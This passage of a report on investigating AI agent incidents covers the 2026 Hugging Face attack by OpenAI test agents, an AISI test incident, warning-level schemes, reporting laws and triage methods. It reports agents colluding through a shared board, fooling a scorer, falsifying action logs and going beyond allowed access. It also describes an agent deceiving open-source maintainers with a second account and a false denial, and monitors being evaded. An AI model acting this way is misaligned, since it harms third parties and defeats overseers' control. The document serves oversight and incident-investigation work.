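Colleagues appointed as critics still work for the company. The most thorough attempt so far to bring in outsiders followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents had been causing trouble for a week or more before OpenAI worked out that its agents were behind the attack. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

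Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. Four weeks later, they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR had just listed what such investigations need in general. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reported it, with what the three investigators received.

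| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a bit over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, over three visits |

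The first row matters most. The investigators couldn't rerun OpenAI's main model, an unreleased research system, with one detail changed, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI set the time window, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The agreement fixed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It is a fair one, but its answer is the most likely of the seven to put some of the blame on someone else's benchmark.

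### What the outsiders found

About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and many of these agents had received one of those tasks.

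The agents worked out within hours how to produce the right flag. But they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the specified flaw, so they set out to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they already had.

The investigation also changed the accepted account of the motive. OpenAI had said the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Around 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough, because the two aims overlap and the investigators had no time to inspect the labels closely.

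Most agents seem to have known that the attack wasn't allowed. They often wrote that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

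The evidence of concealment is more mixed. Agents worked hard to mislead the scorer and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. About 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of falsifying the record of an agent's actions. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents intended to hide from people, though they couldn't rule out more skillful tampering that left no trace.

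It is still unclear why so many agents went along. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of this behavior, but testing that idea was out of scope.

### How more data changed the answer

For most of the first two visits, the investigators relied on selected transcripts, eventually about 285, that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators sampled 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

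OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and probably identified the agent behind six others. They also learned that agents had falsified parts of the record, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had published after the second visit, their answer to the question about concealment would have been wrong in an important respect.

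Any investigator with a second record to compare against can use the same check, which measures how complete the data are instead of relying on an assurance that they are complete.

Commenters complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Agents had used similar message boards during training since May, and they compromised OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigation covered neither of these, nor whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The complaint is justified, because a company deciding whether to keep training such models needs to know where the behavior came from and how far it would go, and the outsiders could only establish in detail what happened during one week. In OpenAI's defense, it twice invited the team back for longer than planned and gave them data that exposed the gaps in what it had first provided.

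OpenAI's 37-page report came out on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports are not independent confirmation of each other, because OpenAI drew partly on the outsiders' work, and the outsiders neither saw OpenAI's report beforehand nor checked its claims.

### Independent, with permission

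The case for outside investigators is that a company has a financial interest in the verdict and much of the evidence is secret, so the public needs someone else to examine it. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. Painter is METR's president, so this is also an argument for METR's work.

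But outsiders need the company's permission to get in, and usually to publish. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the private version had more than 100. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgment calls in the drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a team that hopes to be invited back might still soften its wording.

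Anthropic shared unredacted drafts with METR and answered follow-up questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An early version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's argument, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The number fell partly because Anthropic made corrections during the review. This is about the best evidence available that outside criticism improves a company's analysis. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought the model might be capable of misaligned reasoning that it didn't write down.

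A year later, Anthropic could still veto a METR review altogether, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They said that Anthropic had redacted nothing. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." A veto evidently doesn't prevent harsh criticism, but outsiders can't know about reviews that a company blocked or criticisms that reviewers never wrote down.

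On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team would work in the company's offices with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto the team's reports. The company says evaluators should hold no equity in it and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve when evaluators need office space and system access that the company can withdraw. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported the view of Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

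The first results came in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to take the reasoning on trust. This seriously weakens the method, because its main virtue is that other people can follow the steps.

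None of this settles what happened in Anthropic's four hacking incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions a signed agreement for outside work, but METR had apparently not published findings on the incidents by early December. Until it does, the September explanation is the company's own, as was the July one it replaced.

Outside investigators also have opinions. In a personal blog post, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Both organizations exist largely because their staff worry about dangerous AI, and skeptics have said that the investigators found what they were looking for. Those worries don't make the message counts wrong, but the lesson of 1976 applies. A second team with different expectations, working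 from the same transcripts, would make the interpretation more convincing.

### Asking people separately

If the most senior person assessing an incident says "sabotage" before the others have written down their estimates, those estimates are no longer independent. The simplest remedy is to average estimates that people wrote down before any discussion. Averaging such estimates was part of the correction that cut the British analysts' error by 61%.

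The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, adds feedback. Experts give anonymous estimates, usually with reasons, and a coordinator sends everyone a summary. The experts then revise their answers privately, often two or three times, and the coordinator takes the average or median of the last round. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on the method. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of people's first answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general knowledge questions, so the advantage may differ for experts judging an ambiguous log.

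Feedback that contains only numbers can do harm. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to repeatedly estimate facts such as population density. Among those who saw other people's answers, estimates became more similar and confidence grew, but the group became no more accurate. This is a reason for people to exchange their reasoning as well as their figures.

Suppose three investigators put the chance of deliberate evasion at 2%, 5% and 30%. The average is about 12%, but before using it the team should ask the third person why their estimate is so much higher. If that person noticed a comment in the script that the others overlooked, they should all read it and estimate again, privately. If the reason is only a general distrust of AI, the others have little reason to change their estimates.

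### Language models as analysts and judges

The Hugging Face investigators couldn't have read everything themselves. Many of their 1,300 transcripts were longer than a million tokens, and even at a million tokens each, one person reading at an ordinary pace would have needed about 30 working years. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident.

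The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the humans sometimes took a long time to notice the errors in them. One analyst left out a large amount of data when making a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified records missed those made by the agent that had founded the message board.

A subtler problem was that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the action. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysts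 were lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Anthropic's monitor made a similar error when it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) proposed that an AI tool should cite and quote its sources so that an analyst can repeat the work. The tool should also separate facts from characterizations. For example, it should report that a driver under surveillance ran red lights and went the wrong way down a street before it calls the driving "evasive". It should also offer a plausible alternative and explain its weaknesses. McMahon recommended testing tools against these standards and keeping the human analyst responsible for the result.

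Few experiments seem to have had language models carry out a whole structured technique. Research on AI debate comes close to Team A/Team B. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. This is encouraging, but each question had a correct answer in the text, and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. A transcript can supply quotations about what an agent did, but it may not show why the agent did it.

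Adding more AI judges helps less than it seems to, because they make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favored models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

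A short calculation shows what this does to an average. Suppose *n* judges have equally large errors, with variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

Averaging the judgments of ten judges whose errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) reduces the typical error by 68% compared with a single judge. If the correlation is 0.6, ten judges reduce it by only 20%, about as much as 1.6 independent judges would, and even a thousand reduce it by less than 23%. Running the same model ten times may help even less, since every copy shares the same blind spots.

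An investigator who has to rely on AI analysts should therefore use at least one built by a different company from the suspect model. People should read both the passages the analysts select and a random sample of transcripts. Hiding known violations among the transcripts would test the AI analysts too.

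## How should a lab or regulator decide which reports to pursue first?

Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining a single incident, the Hugging Face attack. No safety team can do that for every alarm, and most alarms don't warrant it. Labs and regulators therefore have to choose which alarms to investigate first while they still have little evidence. The choice depends on how often alarms are wrong, how much work an investigation takes and how much harm it could prevent.

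### Nine true alarms and a thousand false ones

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts from its coding agents, and 10 of them contain a genuine attempt to get around oversight. Its detector catches 90% of the genuine cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts.

True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts are genuine, even though the detector is right about 99% of the time. At 20 minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A reviewer who reads only 100, picked at random, will find 0.9 genuine cases on average.

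Lowering the detector's false alarm rate would help far more than catching more of the genuine cases, because harmless transcripts outnumber genuine ones by about 10,000 to 1. At the current rate of 1%, even a detector that found all 10 genuine cases would produce 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the rate to 0.1%, without catching any more genuine cases, would leave about 100 false alarms, and one flagged transcript in 12 would be genuine.

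A second review helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, about 8 genuine cases and 10 false alarms would remain. But if the second reviewer is a similar language model that repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 false alarms remain, and the share of remaining reports that are genuine rises only to 1.6%.

A team should first read transcripts containing warning signs that rarely appear in harmless ones. Suppose a collection has 10 genuine cases and 100,000 harmless transcripts, and a sign appears in 30% of the genuine cases but only one of the harmless transcripts. A search for that sign would find three genuine cases and one false alarm. It would miss the other seven genuine cases, so the team would still need a broader detector.

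A real company wouldn't know that there were 10 genuine cases. It can plant known violations among the transcripts and measure how many its detector catches, but it will struggle to find the genuine cases the detector missed. In this example, one genuine case is among about 99,000 unflagged transcripts, so people could read thousands without finding it.

### When an investigation is worth its cost

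A simple rule for escalating a report is to investigate when the probability of the serious explanation, times the loss that an investigation could avoid, exceeds the cost of investigating:

P × L > C, or equivalently P > C ÷ L

If the avoidable loss is 100 times the cost of investigating, the threshold for investigating is a probability of 1%. In the invented case of the deleted script, the probability of deliberate evasion before the rerun was 2.6% by Bayes' rule. That is high enough to justify an investigation, even though recklessness (54%) and mistake (43%) were far more likely.

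An investigation's expected benefit includes only the losses it could prevent. If an agent has already sent the company's secrets to a stranger, an investigation can't undo that leak, though it might prevent the next one. An investigation can also fail to find the truth. If it would expose evasion only half the time, its expected benefit falls from 2.6 times its cost to 1.3 times, which still justifies investigating. At 30%, the benefit falls to 0.78 times the cost, and the team should look for a better or cheaper test.

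The team can use the same rule to decide when to stop. If the agent no longer deletes the script once the script has stopped slowing the build, the probability of evasion falls to 0.3%, well below the threshold. That figure assumes a starting probability of 2%. If the starting probability were 10%, the same result would only lower it to 1.8%, and the team should run another test. The team should tell the head of safety when the decision to continue an investigation depends on a guess about base rates.

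Each possible response has its own threshold, so the company may act on an explanation even if it isn't the most likely one. Saving the transcript takes almost no effort, so a team should do it for nearly any report. Halting the agent everywhere might cost 20 times as much as investigating, which would raise the threshold for a halt to 20%. The 2.6% chance of evasion then justifies an investigation but not a halt. If the deletions persist in the rerun, the chance rises to 9%, which is still too low for a halt. With the higher starting guess, it rises to 36%, which is high enough.

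When a team can't pursue every report that passes the test, it can rank them by the loss it expects to avoid for each dollar spent. The figures below are invented and assume that the next step would show conclusively whether the report is true.

| Report | Chance of the serious explanation | Avoidable loss | Cost of next step | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous screenshot of a model planning to copy itself | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $100 | $10.00 |
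| Support chatbot inventing a refund policy | 90% | $10,000 | $3,000 | $3.00 |
| Agent deleting its monitoring script | 2.6% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $2.60 |

The screenshot is the least credible of the three reports but comes first, because asking the person who posted it for a shared chat link takes very little effort. If no link arrives, the report will drop down the list because the next step will take more work.

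The rule's weak point is the estimate of the loss. Anyone who imagines a big enough catastrophe can push any report to the top, and an engineer who wants to avoid a delay can assume that little is at stake. A company can limit both problems by agreeing on rough losses for different kinds of incident before one happens. It should also update those figures as its models improve, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) failed to do quickly enough in 2026.

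### An alert at the UK institute

On the morning of July 28, 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. They ended every run of the test and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

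AISI was comparing seven models on two simulated networks that agents try to break into. To test the models' full capabilities, it gave them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Agents went beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs and one among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The difference in rates is hard to interpret because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

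The technical report that Willison quotes describes the most serious sequence. Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code, then created a second account to endorse the change and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It also planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the support would look independent. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

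AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed. The agent's actions clearly deceived people, but that doesn't show it knew they were real, because an agent can also deceive someone it takes for a scripted character, as Mythos 5 may have done in Anthropic's tests. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt contributed by leading the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

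AISI's staff didn't need to settle any of this before stopping the test. Harmless test runs presumably rarely use Tor, so the alert was worth an immediate look. But it came three days after the activity began, and from general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the test. AISI is now building monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It also admits it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Under the escalation rule, this means AISI was still using an old estimate of the avoidable loss after that loss had grown.

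### Indicators and warning levels

Intelligence agencies decide in advance what to watch for. American agencies developed this practice, called indications and warning, during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. An indicator is an event that would suggest a threat is growing, and an indication is evidence that the event has happened. For the agent that deleted its monitoring script, indicators might include disabling a second monitor, editing a log or using a colleague's password. If the team writes these down early, it will find them harder to explain away later, and it can program its monitors to search for them.

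The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, adapted the method to loss of control, where people can no longer stop or reverse what an AI system does. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation) and gradual drift in a model's behavior. It describes "five warning levels" but lists six, numbered 0 to 5.

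| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern of incidents in real use, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
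| 5, emergency | Control has broken down and corrective measures don't work |

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, August 2026) placed three sets of incidents at Level 2: the attack on Hugging Face, the three intrusions that Anthropic had disclosed by then, and the AISI case. It placed them there because all of them had reached systems in real use and involved unauthorized resource acquisition.

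The scheme's criteria could justify other levels. All three sets began in tests, so someone who thinks the setting matters more than the target might choose Level 1. But two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, and the commentary found two in the Hugging Face case and three in the AISI case. Three in one case is a criterion for Level 4, although it is unclear whether a case must also meet the other criteria on that line. The commentary also miscounts AISI's findings, attributing 15 of 17 actions to Mythos 5 when AISI reported 17 of 19.

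The 2025 deletion of a company's database by a Replit coding agent is just as hard to place. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret it as deception, self-preservation and scheming. On that reading, a single case in real use involved three indicators and lost data, so a reader could argue that the world had reached Level 4 before any of the 2026 attacks. They take no position on the current level.

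One problem is that the levels mix criteria for how bad a single case is with criteria for how common such cases are. A safety team assessing one report needs the severity criteria. The frequency criteria are more useful to a government, but they depend on incident counts, which can rise because more people are using agents or because companies have started to disclose more.

Nobody seems to have validated the levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based the scheme on four closed-door discussions, interviews with experts and two tabletop exercises. Their method didn't include a test of whether different people would assign the same level to the same incident, or whether higher levels predict worse outcomes. Agreement could be tested easily: several people could separately rate 30 past incidents, and the institute could publish how often they agreed.

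### When the label contains the verdict

Some of the indicators assume the motive that an investigation is supposed to establish. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals while appearing aligned, but they also count missing or inconsistent reasoning text and made-up explanations as signs of it, all of which a confused model can produce. They classify the resistance to shutdown in Palisade Research's experiments as self-preservation, though later experiments at Google DeepMind suggested that unclear instructions explained much of it.

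The August commentary has a similar problem. It lists scheming among the behaviors that the incidents had in common, but doesn't assign any of the three sets to that indicator. It also concludes that the agents seem to have focused on finishing their tasks, with no broader goal. An official who reads only the opening could think the incidents involved scheming.

For triage, it is safer to rate severity from facts that anyone with the logs can check. The triage form could record which systems the agent reached, whether anyone had authorized that, whether a person could have stopped it in time, and whether the company can undo the effects. For example, an entry could say that "the agent created a second account to endorse its own code." Any claim that "the agent schemed" should wait until the conclusion, and should appear there only if the evidence supports it.

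The Institute for Security and Technology also notes three conditions that the incidents shared: developers or testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. These are sensible reasons to move a report up the list, but they don't predict an incident very well by themselves, since the agents stayed within the limits in 112 of AISI's 122 runs under similar conditions.

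### Reporting deadlines in December 2026

The law may require a company to act before it finishes triage. The main rules for developers of the most capable models are the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
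| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026.

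Under the code, the reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. For all four kinds of event in the code, it is enough to suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The root-cause analysis can come later, so the company can meet the first deadline without guessing at a motive, but it should say which facts it doesn't have yet. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

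High-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine, have a separate reporting duty under Article 73 of the act. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers this duty but not the one for general-purpose models. One purpose of the Article 73 duty is to give the authorities early warning, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Until a company has informed the authorities, Article 73 also bars it from altering the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the cause, so investigators should experiment on a copy. The EU reset its timetable for high-risk systems in 2026, according to VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*, so companies need to check which duties already apply to them.

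California and New York define a critical safety incident almost identically, but their reporting deadlines run from different points. *California SB 53* (2025) counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under New York's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by putting off its determination. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the state's rules are in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

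The definitions also require a judgment about motive. The one most relevant to the deleted script, which also appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), depends on whether the model was deceiving its own developer. Leaving a deletion out of a summary might count as deception if the agent was evading oversight, but probably doesn't if the agent was careless. A 2.6% chance of evasion is a good reason to investigate but would hardly amount to a reasonable belief. If later tests make evasion much more likely, the company can report it then, and both states accept amended reports.

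The attempt that AISI stopped would probably not qualify in either state, because the agent deceived volunteers on GitHub, not Anthropic, and nobody was hurt. Under the EU code it looks more like a near miss, which companies have to mention only when it is part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. A regulator that relies only on mandatory reports could miss some of the most informative cases.

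Regulators also have to triage. California and New York must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public, so developers' reports come first by law. Officials usually can't rerun the model, so the easiest useful step is often to ask the company to preserve its records and send the relevant ones. Individual reports are exempt from public records laws, but California will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. These may eventually help outsiders estimate base rates.

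### What fits into hours, days and weeks

In the first few hours, a team should save the evidence, contain anything that might still be doing harm, and grade the source and the claim separately. It can then list the possible explanations, assign rough probabilities, and look for one or two facts that would distinguish between them. The team should also spend twenty minutes checking the assumptions behind the company's first statement, because the company may have to tell an authority something within 24 hours. It can leave a full matrix of hypotheses and evidence for later.

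In two or three days, a team has time for reruns with one detail changed. A small matrix can help the team choose which reruns to do, and several people can write down their probability estimates separately before the team averages them. A premortem on the draft verdict takes less than an hour. By New York's 72-hour deadline, a company should be able to describe what happened and which explanations it is still testing.

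Some work takes weeks. The team may need to edit the model's reasoning at many points, or train a model to misbehave and check that the test would expose it. It may also need to search other transcripts for similar cases and bring in outsiders. The code's four-week updates suit this work because each one lets the company correct the previous one. Nobody has tested which combination of techniques works best under a deadline, so a company should rehearse its own combination on an old incident and time each step.

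### The records each explanation needs

None of these steps is possible if the evidence is gone. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that by the time a company learns of an incident, information about the lead-up is often scattered and easily overwritten. Companies therefore have to keep records before anything goes wrong.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include what a developer put into the training data, contextual factors include hostile instructions planted in a web page, and cognitive factors include misunderstanding a request. Their advice on record keeping suggests a different record for each explanation of the deleted script.

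| Explanation | Record that would help most |
|---|---|
| Hoax or misreport | The server's own list of deletions, stored where the agent can't change it |
| Prompting by a person | Every input, including the system prompt and the files and web pages the agent read |
| Faulty test setup | The test's configuration, network settings and instructions |
| Mistake | A snapshot of the files as the agent saw them, with the output of each tool |
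| Recklessness | Any warnings or permission notices, with the time the agent received them |
| Knowing violation | The original reasoning text, the agent's other sessions and a working copy of the model |

The need for a working copy of the model is easy to overlook. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack did not have one for the main model.

Keeping all logs forever would be expensive and would invade the privacy of users who did nothing unusual. A company could keep ordinary logs for a limited time and preserve the full record whenever a monitor or a person raises an alarm. The limit shouldn't be too short, because an incident may be discovered long after it happens. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August 2026, about seven months after it happened, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the record. The European Commission code requires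 companies to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

### How to word the finding

The person who has to act on a finding may read only its first few lines, and words such as "probably" mean different things to different people. *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), the analytic standard for US intelligence agencies, assigns a probability range to each of seven terms.

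| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates the probability of an event from confidence, which describes how good the basis for the judgment is, including the amount and quality of the evidence. Agencies usually rate confidence as low, moderate or high. An analyst who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows nothing about a dispute might also say 50%, but with low confidence. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

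The terms can mislead when used alone. Before the rerun, recklessness has a "roughly even chance" at 54% and mistake is "unlikely" at 43%, although the two are close. Evasion, at 2.6%, has "almost no chance", which sounds like permission to stop investigating. The scale also has no term for anything below 1%, where some serious AI risks may lie. A finding should therefore give the number beside the term and explain separately why the company is acting on it. For the deleted script, it might read:

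> The transcript and the server's records both show that the agent deleted its monitoring script on Tuesday afternoon. There is a roughly even chance (54%) that the agent wanted a faster build and ignored signs that the script mattered. An honest mistake is slightly less probable (43%). There is almost no chance (2.6%) that the agent was trying to escape monitoring, but a starting assumption less favorable to the agent would raise that figure to 13%. These estimates leave out the possibility that the agent knew its developers wanted the script and deleted it only for speed. The team has low confidence in this assessment because all the evidence about motive comes from text that the agent wrote, and nobody has reliable figures on how often agents try to escape monitoring. The team has restricted the agent's permissions and is investigating further because an attempt to escape monitoring could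 be very harmful. It will rerun the agent with a version of the script that doesn't slow the build, and will raise its estimate of evasion if the deletions continue.

Careful wording also has legal value. California and New York prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that has recorded its doubts will find it easier to show that the exception applies.

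Probability and confidence can then change independently. A second complaint about slow builds might raise the probability of recklessness from 54% to 59%, enough to change the term from "roughly even chance" to "likely". It would give the team no reason for more confidence, though, because it also comes from the agent's own writing. If the deletions stop in the rerun, the probability rises to 65%, and the team could reasonably raise its confidence to moderate because the judgment would no longer depend entirely on what the agent wrote.
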